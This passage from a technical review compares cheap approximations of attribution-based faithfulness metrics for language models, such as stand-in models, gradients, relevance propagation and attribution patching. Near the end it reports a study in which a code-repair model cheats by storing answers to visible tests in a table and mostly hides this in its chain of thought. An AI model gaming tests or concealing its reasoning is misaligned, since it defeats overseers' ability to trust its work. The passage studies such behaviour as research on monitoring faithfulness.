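Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested these techniques on two large models, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The Llama stand-ins had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen stand-ins ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion. They took about 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers).

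On HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's sentence scores correlated at 0.94 with the large model's, and the 1-billion-parameter model's at 0.88. However, most sentences in a document have almost no effect on the answer, so the main accuracy measure, average precision, focuses on the few that do. A statistical test for outliers identifies the influential parts, which are those with unusually high exact scores. The evaluator then ranks all parts by their approximate scores and, at the position of each influential part, calculates what share of the parts ranked so far are influential. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If two influential sentences rank first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

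By this measure, the techniques gave better accuracy for the time spent than nearly all the alternatives. These included attention weights, gradients, text similarity and ContextCite, a method that fits a linear model to randomly shortened documents. The exception was attention weights on Qwen, which did unexpectedly well. Stand-ins from a different family, such as a Mistral model for Llama, were somewhat less accurate. Keeping only the ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored highest retained 85% of the influential ones.

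The fastest combinations of these shortcuts were more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. At a speedup of 300, mean average precision on HotpotQA fell by only 10%, measured against human annotations of the important sentences. Faithfulness depends instead on agreement with the large model's own scores, which Liu, Kandpal and Raffel report that their shortcuts preserve less well. A small model can find the sentences that people mark as supporting the answer even if the large model relied on something else.

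Agreement between models may also be weaker for words than for sentences. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 2 to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. For each pair of models, they divided the number of words in both models' top three by the number in either.

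| Models compared (billions of parameters) | Overlap with LIME | Overlap with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 13 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.39 to 0.57 |
| 70 and 7 | 0.18 to 0.19 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| 13 and 7 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.20 means that two models share one of their top three words. Two random sets of three words from a typical 25-word input would have an average overlap of about 0.08, so the LIME agreement is above chance but low. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the attribution methods, because LIME and SHAP give very different results for the same pair of models. Comparing two LIME runs on one model would have shown how much of the disagreement is noise. Still, a stand-in that reliably finds the sentence containing an answer may be much less reliable for the token-level lists that CC-SHAP compares.

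### Checking a stand-in before using it

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME and KernelSHAP, with 1,000 masked inputs per example, to explain models available only through paid APIs. At the prices the paper lists, explaining OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 examples would cost more than $100. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $0.07 and $0.14 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

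Their framework tests a stand-in twice. For each task, the evaluator draws inputs on which both models give the same answer and computes an explanation from each model. An explanation's fidelity, q, is how accurately its linear model predicts the expensive model's outputs on masked inputs. The evaluator then calculates

d = q(stand-in's explanation) − 0.9 × q(expensive model's own explanation)

and keeps adding inputs until the 95% confidence interval for the average of d excludes zero, up to a maximum of 50 inputs. The stand-in passes if the whole interval is above zero. After that, the evaluator checks each new input separately and uses the stand-in only if the two models give the same answer. Otherwise the expensive model has to explain itself.

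With this screening, the stand-ins' explanations kept over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's explanations at 9.5% of the cost. That cost is an average over three datasets and counts small models run on the evaluator's own hardware as free. At API prices for the cheapest stand-ins, the average is about 12.6%. With local stand-ins, the cost of LIME explanations varied by task, from about 4% of the full cost for short factual questions to 7% for judging the sentiment of film reviews and 18% for MMLU, a set of exam questions. MMLU required separate screening for each of five subjects, and every question where the models disagreed went back to GPT-4o.

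The screening rarely approved an inadequate stand-in. Of those it approved for LIME, 94% to 100% met the 90% standard, although it also rejected 20% to 24% of the adequate ones. Stand-ins were less useful on subjects that require calculation. On high-school chemistry questions, LIME explanations from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 59% accuracy, compared with 80% for GPT-4o's own explanations. Dropping the questions on which the models disagreed raised the accuracy of Qwen's explanations to 73%, but an evaluator who needs every question explained would have to pay for GPT-4o's explanations of the dropped ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues expect the same weakness on other tasks that demand difficult reasoning.

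Two models that pass the screening may still rely on different words, because the task-level test concerns an average and the check on each input compares only the answers. Rai and colleagues give examples where all three Llama models answered correctly but LIME highlighted very different words for each. Fidelity can also be a lenient measure. If 80% of the masked inputs leave the answer unchanged, a list of zeros, which predicts no change, has a fidelity of 80%.

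The explanations were still good enough for some practical purposes. Liu, Yu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed the examples with negative scores in an explanation. On film reviews, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with a stand-in's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% after random deletions.

### Estimating all leave-one-out values at once

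A newer approach keeps the large model but tries to avoid a separate pass for every token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give each token i a dial w(i) that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and weaken the model's attention to the token as the dial turns. The response's log probability becomes a smooth function of the dials, which they expand as a Taylor series around the full prompt. For a single token with its dial at 1, the series is

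change in log probability = slope + second-order term + third-order term + ...

One backward pass gives the slopes for all tokens. The higher-order terms are harder, because computing them separately for each token would again make the work grow with the number of tokens. The algorithm instead adjusts all the tokens together, in random proportions, and measures how the slopes change.

In the second-order case, for example, let M(i,j) be the coefficient for tokens i and j, so that M(i,i) is the term the evaluator wants for token i. One measurement gives the sum of M(i,j) × g(j) over all j, where the random proportions g(j) are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying that sum by g(i) and averaging over many draws leaves only M(i,i), because g(i) × g(j) averages to zero for any other token j. The same measurements work for every token. The full algorithm uses complex-valued random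 numbers to extend the method to higher orders, and it runs an exact pass for the tokens whose estimates look least certain.

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which requires the terms of the series to shrink quickly as their order rises. If it holds, then with 99% probability every estimate has an error of at most a constant times ε, and the number of evaluations grows in proportion to

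√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or to the number of tokens, if that is smaller. The length of the prompt doesn't otherwise matter. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of measurements can do better by more than a constant factor. For ε = 0.01 the expression is about 215, multiplied by an unspecified constant, and each evaluation takes more work than an ordinary forward pass. The method therefore offers little for a 100-token question, where leave-one-out takes 101 passes, but could save a great deal on a document of 100,000 tokens. It requires access to the model's weights, so it can't replace stand-ins for models behind an API.

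The experiment uses only one prompt, with 12 passages, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Liaw and colleagues computed the exact score of the one passage that contains the answer and used the algorithm to estimate the scores of the other eleven. The estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier algorithm with the same number of random draws. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that computing all 12 values directly may be faster. The experiment provides no evidence of a speedup on a large model, and it estimates leave-one-out values, not Shapley values.

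### Comparing models through stand-ins

Most of this evidence concerns finding the passages that matter for one model's answer, which a stand-in can do well without resembling the model. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) use models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to find the earlier step, such as a user's request or a policy, that an AI agent's action was based on. They score the results against annotations that people checked. On actions by agents with open weights, some stand-ins found the annotated step more reliably than the acting model's own attributions did, although they were less likely to choose the same actions. This helps someone looking for the justification for an action, but if another model's attributions can beat the acting model's own, the test isn't measuring what is particular to the acting model.

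Ranking models by faithfulness depends on those details. Suppose models A and B both answer "windy" to the sailing question and both explain "Wind pushes". Model A's answer has the contribution ratios from the earlier example, 0.6 for "sails", 0.3 for "full" and 0.1 for "today". Model B relied mostly on "today", so its ratios are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the explanation has ratios of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both models, A scores 0.98 and B scores 0.32. But a single stand-in used for both models would give them the same score, because it receives the same question, answer and explanation each time.

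In practice, two models will write different explanations, and a shared stand-in will usually score them differently. The scores depend on how much each explanation uses words that the stand-in associates with the answer, so a model that writes conventional explanations could rank above one that accurately reports an unusual reason. In the earlier formula for proxy scores, a shared stand-in brings b, the multiplier on a model's true score, close to zero, leaving mostly bias and noise. This is especially serious when an auditor compares two versions of one model, because their answers and explanations may be nearly identical even if further training has changed what drives them.

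Giving each model a stand-in from its own family preserves more of the difference, but the stand-ins may not be equally accurate. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies a related problem, finding the training examples that most influence a model's behaviour. It reports that rankings of examples carry over partly from one model to another, but that a model's own scores generally work best. Among Qwen models of different sizes, how well the rankings carried over depended on the direction of transfer and had no simple relation to size. If attributions to the input behave similarly, choosing stand-ins with a tenth of each large model's parameters would not make them equally biased. One family's small model might match its large model closely while another's does not, which could reverse the ranking of the large models.

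Caching is suitable for ranking models because it doesn't change what the evaluator measures. Scoring paragraphs instead of sentences is also reasonable if every model scores itself on the same paragraphs, although it may still affect scores unequally when models differ in how they use repeated information. A smaller stand-in model is suitable for choosing which passages of one model's context a person should read, as long as nobody treats the stand-in's scores as evidence of that model's faithfulness.

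As a compromise, a stand-in can discard some of the text before each large model rescores the rest. The final scores come from the models under comparison, so they still reflect differences in how those models use the remaining text. But the stand-in may discard text that an unfaithful model relied on. For example, a small model might ignore the hint "my friend thinks it was calm" and remove it, even though the hint changed the large model's answer. Running the large model once more on only the retained text can often reveal this. If the probability of its response changes a lot, the discarded text mattered, and the evaluator should restore it.

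An evaluator who has to rank models by stand-in scores alone should first check for model-specific bias by comparing stand-in and full CC-SHAP scores on the same few hundred examples for each large model. If the average difference between the two scores varies by 0.02 across models, two models whose stand-in scores are 0.10 apart are probably in the right order. If their scores are only 0.01 apart, the evaluator can't tell from them which model is more faithful.

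## Gradients and other one-pass readings in place of interventions

Most of the shortcuts so far still remove parts of the input and record what changes, even when they use a smaller model. Gradient attribution instead uses the gradients from one backward pass through the large model to predict the effect of each removal, without removing anything. This requires access to the model's weights.

### The slope as a prediction of removal

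Removing token i means replacing x(i), the vector that represents it, with a neutral one, b, such as the vector of a padding token. If the output f changed along a straight line between the two, the fall would equal the distance times the slope:

LOO(i) = f(x(i)) − f(b) ≈ (x(i) − b) · ∂f/∂x(i)

The right-hand side is the first-order term of a Taylor series, and setting b to zero gives the common version of gradient attribution. A gradient therefore estimates the leave-one-out value. It shares leave-one-out's weakness with redundant clues and adds an error wherever f is curved.

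That error can be very large. Suppose an evaluator fades the word "sails" out of the sailing prompt with a dial t, which runs from 1 (present) to 0 (removed), and the log odds of "windy" are −2 + 8t. Removing the word lowers the probability of "windy" from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the probability curve has flattened out by the time t reaches 1, which is called saturation. Its slope there is only 8 × 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.02, so judging by the gradient, the word would seem hardly to matter. The gradient can also overestimate the effect. If the log odds were −6 + 6t, removing the word would lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.002, but the slope at t = 1 would be 1.5, three times the true effect.

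Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging slopes at several points along the path. The table uses the first curve, with slopes measured at the midpoints of equal segments.

| Method | Backward passes | Estimated fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full input | 1 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, 2 points | 2 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points | 4 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 8 | 0.88 |
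| Actual removal | 0 | 0.88 |

Removing a single token takes only one extra forward pass, so gradients save no time in this example. They save time when a question has many tokens, because the evaluator can fade all the tokens together and get every token's slope from the same backward passes. With 25 points, this takes about as much compute as 50 forward passes, whatever the question's length. Leave-one-out takes 101 forward passes for a 100-token question, but it needs less compute than gradients for questions shorter than about 50 tokens.

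Fading all the tokens together also changes what integrated gradients estimates. Suppose the output splits into pieces c(G), one for each group of tokens, as before, and fading multiplies each piece by the dials of all the tokens in its group. The slope for token i at the full input is then the sum of c(G) over the groups that contain it, which is its leave-one-out value. The average slope along the path is the sum of c(G)/|G| over the same groups, which is its Shapley value. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but it explains why integrated gradients can divide the credit between two redundant clues when a single gradient gives both of them nothing. Integrated gradients is therefore the more natural gradient method to substitute for Shapley values in CC-SHAP, and Admoni and colleagues used it this way.

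### Saturation and the consistency score

A very confident answer degrades CC-SHAP less than the 0.02 in the table suggests. When the final probability p is close to 1, every token's slope shrinks by the same factor, p(1 − p), but this factor cancels when the evaluator divides by the sum of absolute values.

Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can affect one token and not the others. Suppose the true ratios are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the explanation. The score is then 0.98. If saturation reduces only the first token's slope for the answer to a tenth of its true value, the score falls to 0.77. A model whose internal signals saturate more often could therefore look less self-consistent for a reason unrelated to its explanations.

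Gradients also save less compute on long explanations than on short answers. With teacher forcing, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all the explanation's tokens, but a backward pass gives slopes for only one output value. CC-SHAP needs a separate list of input-token contributions for each explanation token, so a 100-token explanation of a 100-token question requires 100 backward passes. Each processes 150 tokens on average, so together with the forward pass they take about as much compute as 76 full forward passes. Leave-one-out takes 101 full forward passes, so computing one gradient per explanation token saves only about a quarter of the compute.

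The evaluator can get the full saving by computing one gradient for the log probability of the whole explanation, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. As with masking, using a single list of scores for the whole explanation changes the metric, so we need to test separately whether this version agrees with CC-SHAP.

### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

Layer-wise relevance propagation also uses one forward and one backward pass, but it replaces the slope with rules for dividing up the output score. The backward pass distributes the score layer by layer until it reaches the input tokens, keeping the total constant throughout.

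The difficult step is attention, which builds a new representation of each token as a weighted average of vectors called values. A function called softmax turns raw matching scores into these weights, which add up to 1. One set of rules, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the values and the weights, and sends the weights' half back through the softmax using a linear approximation. An older set, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values.

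In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared both with leave-one-out on BERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned to classify short sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). They also ran a deletion test, which removes tokens in order of importance and then in the reverse order. A larger gap between the two results means the attribution better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

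| Method | Correlation with LOO, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention weights combined across layers | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement on short sentences. You et al. suggest two reasons. When no token matches strongly, the softmax weights still add up to 1, so the rules spread relevance evenly over tokens whose removal would change almost nothing. When several tokens match strongly and equally, the weights are just as flat, and a linear approximation misses the large effect of removing one of them. You et al. skipped the softmax in one layer at a time and in growing groups of layers to find where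 these problems occur. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers.

The improvement almost disappeared on full reviews, perhaps because long texts contain more correlated words. Even 0.52 is a weak correlation for a method meant to replace leave-one-out. But both propagation methods had a deletion gap on IMDB about twice that of leave-one-out, probably because the test removes many tokens together, while leave-one-out removes them one at a time. A method that correlates poorly with leave-one-out is therefore a poor substitute for it, but may still be good at finding influential words. Integrated gradients did badly on both measures. These results come from one small classifier, so they may not hold for current language models.

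You et al. also show that the rules can give different attributions when the same calculation is done in a different order. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, AttnLRP's rule splits the 24 equally between their product and the 4, then splits the product's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, so the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If the network multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases. In two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, the two sets of attributions correlated at only 0.79. An evaluator who compares models by relevance propagation may therefore pick up differences in how the models arrange their arithmetic.

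Newer methods are designed for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the change in each token's vector under masking by a slope carried back through the network, which gives every token a positive or negative score for its effect on a fixed response. In tests that hide relevant tokens in a long text, on a model with ordinary attention, DeltaTrace found 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of them than FlashTrace, an earlier method. On a second model, which mixes ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 9 tasks by one deletion score and on 12 by another. These tests measure how well the methods find influential tokens, but they don't show whether either method would rank explanations or models in the same order as Shapley values.

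### Patching components inside a model

Gradients have been used for longer as substitutes for interventions on a model's internal components, such as neurons or attention heads. The standard intervention is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as one asking which country Barcelona is in and one asking the same about Beijing. The researcher then repeats the first run with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the second, and measures how much the output changes.

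Interventions need a separate forward pass for each component at each token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion pairs of neuron and token position in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a is a component's signal on the first prompt, a′ its signal on the second and L the output measure, then

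effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

This is the earlier first-order formula with the second prompt's signal in place of the neutral vector. Computing it takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the estimates with the true effects for connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. That doesn't follow, because the low slope comes from scatter. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so a slope of 0.531 with a correlation of 0.52 means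 that estimated and true effects varied by almost the same amount. Some of the largest estimates were too high, however, and when Syed and colleagues gradually changed the signals on those connections, the effect changed steeply at first and then levelled off.

These rough estimates were still good for choosing connections. On two of three tasks, they were better than an established search based on activation patching at recovering the circuits that researchers had previously identified by hand. Choosing well only requires important connections to score higher than unimportant ones. The estimates fail, though, if the output measure is the distance between the patched model's output and the original output. That distance is at its minimum in the unpatched run, so every slope, and therefore every estimate, is zero.

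### Two corrections and a check for missed components

Researchers can detect overestimates by patching the highest-scoring components to measure their true effects. Underestimates are more dangerous because researchers are unlikely to check components that appear to do nothing. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes of underestimates.

One source of error is saturation in attention. A component that feeds directly into the softmax may have a gradient near zero, even though replacing its signal would move the attention to a different token. The correction calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all such components takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

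The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 0.50 directly and lowers it by 0.45 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.05. If the linear approximation makes the second effect 10% too large, the estimate becomes 0.50 − 0.495 = 0.005, a tenth of the true value. The correction repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution each time, then adds the absolute values of the results and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a 12-layer model where one later layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives 0.50, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.005. The total is 0.55, and dividing it by 11 gives 0.05. The component no longer looks negligible, though the exact match with its true effect is a coincidence of these numbers.

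On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives Kramár and colleagues tried, and the corrections reduced the number of components it missed. In their main example for attention components, most of that improvement came from the softmax correction. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

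The paper also provides a way to bound the effects that the method missed. The researcher sets aside the highest-scoring components, repeatedly patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with the average of those that don't. A statistical test on these differences gives an upper limit on the largest missed effect at, say, 99% confidence. The limit assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up. An evaluator could check gradient attributions to input tokens in the same way, by masking random groups of the lowest-scoring tokens.

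### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. With δ for the change in a component's signal and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the output,

effect of patching = slope · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Computing the whole matrix H would take far too long, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. The size of the new term relative to the first-order estimate,

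R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |slope · δ|)

also serves as a warning. When R is close to 1, curvature could double the estimate or wipe it out.

On the saturating curve for "sails", the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.02 to only 0.10, far below the true 0.88, because the curve is so flat at the full input that its curvature is tiny too. But R is about 4, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend, so the warning still works. For such cases, they split the change into smaller steps and recalculate slope and curvature at each one. Four steps give 0.95 on this curve and take eight backward passes. Integrated gradients reached 0.88 with the same number of passes.

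Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows the average error for the five most important components in six of them, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, and in the fact task it must supply a piece of knowledge.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
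|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

On the name task, five steps removed most of the error for two of the three models. For Pythia, a single step more than doubled the error because the change in the signal was too large for a local approximation. None of the corrections helped much on the fact task, which is odd because integrated gradients should converge on the exact effect of a patch with enough points. For Pythia on facts, five second-order steps and ten-point integrated gradients nearly agree, yet both are about 64% off. Either the output changes so abruptly along the path that both methods miss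 it, or the estimates and the reference don't measure quite the same intervention.

Attribution patching can rank attention heads fairly well even when its estimates of their effects have large errors. For Gemma 2 2B on facts, the average error was 52%, but the ranking of all heads had a Kendall's tau of 0.72 against the true effects, so about 14% of pairs were in the wrong order. The lowest tau was 0.35, for Pythia 410M, where about a third of pairs were in the wrong order. Corrections mattered most near the cutoff for including a head in a circuit. One GPT-2 head had the 7th largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching and 12th after correction.

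Attribution patching needs only one backward pass for all components, but the second-order term needs separate passes for each one. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend correcting only the components that R flags. On GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. For the two largest models, the one-step correction took 2.4 to 29 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients on individual heads.

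### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure the error on a sample of neurons instead of calculating it. For each layer and prompt, they patch a few neurons spread across high and low estimates and find the median difference between the true effect and the estimate. They add this median to the estimates of all unmeasured neurons, then use the rest of their 256 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. A few neurons have huge errors, which distort a mean more than a median. For example, if five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.08.

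The average error was 17% to 26% lower on Gemma 2 9B, and 14% to 18% lower on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, than when the same running time was spent only on measuring the largest estimates. The choice of sample mattered, because calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it for Gemma on the name task.

Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate can't change their order, so most of this gain is in how accurate the estimates' sizes are. In the earlier formula for proxy scores, the added number corrects the constant a, which never affected the ranking. A correction specific to each component can change the order, and Zhang and colleagues tried one on attention heads. They measured each head's average error on some prompts and used it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new ones. On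 the fact task, the error of these averages fell by 75% to 79% for two Qwen models. On the name task, it rose by 52% for Qwen 2.5. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were unrepresentative.

The same risk arises when an auditor estimates a proxy's bias for each model from a few scores from a compute-intensive metric such as CC-SHAP. If the auditor runs CC-SHAP only on outputs the proxy has flagged, the measured bias may not hold for the rest. Scoring a random sample of each model's outputs avoids this.

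### Gradient shares and the order of two models

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* ranks models by faithfulness, which none of the patching studies does. Its measures compare how much the answer depends on the prompt with how much it depends on the chain of thought. The paper describes unfaithful answers as shortcuts past the reasoning, derives three requirements from that description, and measures them in several ways.

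| Requirement | Measure | More faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought determines the answer | Uncertainty of a separate model about the answer, given only the chain of thought | Low |
| The prompt adds nothing further | Change in the answer's probabilities when the answer can't draw on the prompt | Low |
| | Prompt's share of the gradient | Low |
| The model uses its chain of thought | Change in the answer's probabilities when the answer can't draw on the chain of thought | High |
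| | Chain of thought's share of the gradient | High |

The masking measures block attention between the answer and one part of the text. To get the gradient shares, the evaluator takes the length of the gradient vector at every token, adds the lengths over the prompt or the chain of thought, and divides by the total over the whole text.

The validation uses Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with hints added to the prompts. It includes only questions where the hint changed the model's answer. Four frontier models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. By this criterion, 89.4% of Qwen's chains of thought were faithful, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek's. The uncertainty measure and both gradient shares also ranked Qwen above DeepSeek, but the masking measure for the third requirement ranked DeepSeek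 higher, by a statistically significant margin.

The paper attributes the reversal to an unexplained bias in that measure. Redundancy may be the cause, because blocking the chain of thought is a form of leave-one-out. When a model openly follows a hint, the hint appears in both the prompt and the chain of thought. Blocking the chain of thought then changes little, since the model can still use the hint in the prompt.

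With only two models, a random order would be right half the time. The three successes also aren't independent, because a larger share of the gradient for the chain of thought usually means a smaller share for the prompt. The significance tests compare examples, so they show that the two models differ on each measure, but not that any measure tracks faithfulness. The measure that reversed the order also passed them. At least four models are needed before a perfect order is unlikely to arise by chance. With four, the probability is 1 in 24.

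Gradient shares may also depend on length. If every token had the same gradient, a model that wrote 900 tokens of reasoning after a 100-token prompt would have a chain-of-thought share of 0.90, and one that wrote 300 would have 0.75. A model could look more faithful because it writes more, so an evaluator should compare shares at similar lengths or divide by the number of tokens.

More evidence comes from *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which uses five methods to train a small Gemma model to repair code. The model can cheat by storing the answers to the visible tests in a table. With ordinary training and one of the alternatives, it almost never mentioned the table in its chain of thought. The versions trained with the other three methods mentioned it much more often and also had lower prompt shares. This supports the measure, although these are all versions of one model and some of the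 training methods act directly on gradients.

The gradient shares had one clear advantage over masking in these experiments. When the code-repair model was almost certain of its answers, the prompt's gradient share changed smoothly, while the masking measure for the prompt rose and fell with the remaining uncertainty. Dividing by the total gradient probably helps, because it cancels the shrinkage that affects all tokens equally.

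### Shared features and their effect on the answer

Another one-pass approach compares the features active inside the model when it answers directly with those active when it answers after a chain of thought. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to list the features active in the model's internal state at the answer in each case, then scores their overlap in three ways. The first score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, by analogy with CC-SHAP. The second divides the number of features active in both cases by the number active in either. The third measures how strongly the direct answer's features are active after the chain of thought.

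The overlap scores were compared with the drop in the answer's probability when the shared features were subtracted from the model's internal state. Across five models and four datasets, the rank correlations between the scores and this drop were negligible to weak, and in some early layers they were negative. When the cosine score was above its median, the drop was above its own median 54% of the time, against 50% expected by chance.

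Those correlations describe single outputs, but we can also compare the five models using the averages that Wang and colleagues publish. The table shows their results on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

| Model | Share of the direct answer's features also active after the chain of thought | Average fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 0.20 |
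| Qwen3 8B | 61% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55% | 0.51 |

The model with the most overlap has the smallest causal effect, and the Spearman correlation between the columns is −0.8. On the other three datasets, the correlation is −0.5, −0.5 and −0.9. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the same five appear each time, but these results don't support ranking models by overlap.

Differences between the autoencoders could explain much of the reversal. Llama's autoencoder has about 18 active features per answer on LogiQA, while Qwen's always has 100, so the same percentage of overlap may not mean the same thing for both. The intervention is also an imperfect reference. Subtracting the shared features lowered the answer's probability by about as much as subtracting an equal number of the strongest features, shared or not, so a model may score highly mainly because its answer depends on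 a few strong features.

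## Two attribution methods applied to the same explanations

Admoni and colleagues scored explanations with both a masking method and a gradient method, so anyone can check whether the two methods lead to the same conclusions. Their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank contains more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. It covers multiple-choice questions and two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

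For each question, a model chose an answer and then wrote five explanations of it. The answer and its explanations required six attributions per method. LIME, the masking method, used 500 masked inputs for each attribution. Layer integrated gradients, which measures slopes at one layer of the network, used 25 gradient points. Each question therefore took 3,000 masked inputs with LIME, while integrated gradients took about as much compute as 300 forward passes.

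Admoni and colleagues applied both methods to the log probability of a whole output, so each explanation has a single list of contributions, whereas CC-SHAP averages the lists for the explanation's tokens. They compared the answer's list with each explanation's list using cosine similarity, as CC-SHAP does, and Spearman correlation.

### Picking the best of five explanations

Admoni and colleagues compared how the two methods ranked the same explanations on 10,880 questions from ECQA. The methods agreed on the top explanation about 20% of the time, and their top-three lists overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings of five candidates would give the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate.

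Admoni and colleagues don't define the top-three overlap, and its chance level depends on the definition.

| Possible definition of top-three overlap | Expected from unrelated rankings |
|---|---|
| Average share of one top three that is also in the other | 0.60 |
| Share of questions where one method's top explanation is in the other's top three | 0.60 |
| Explanations in both top threes, divided by those in either | 0.46 |
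| Share of questions with identical top threes | 0.10 |

An overlap of 0.6 would be slight agreement under the third definition and strong agreement under the last. Admoni and colleagues describe the top threes as "often overlapping", which fits the first definition best. The figure for the top explanation is unambiguous and at the chance level. However, they round it to one decimal, so the unrounded figure could be 0.24. In a sample of this size, that would be real agreement, but too slight to be useful.

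Despite this result, the methods may still measure related things. The five explanations come from one model and justify one answer, so the real differences between them may be smaller than the noise in either method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an extreme example of such noise, in which two runs of the same Shapley estimator on the same credit model and applicant had no features in common in their top three.

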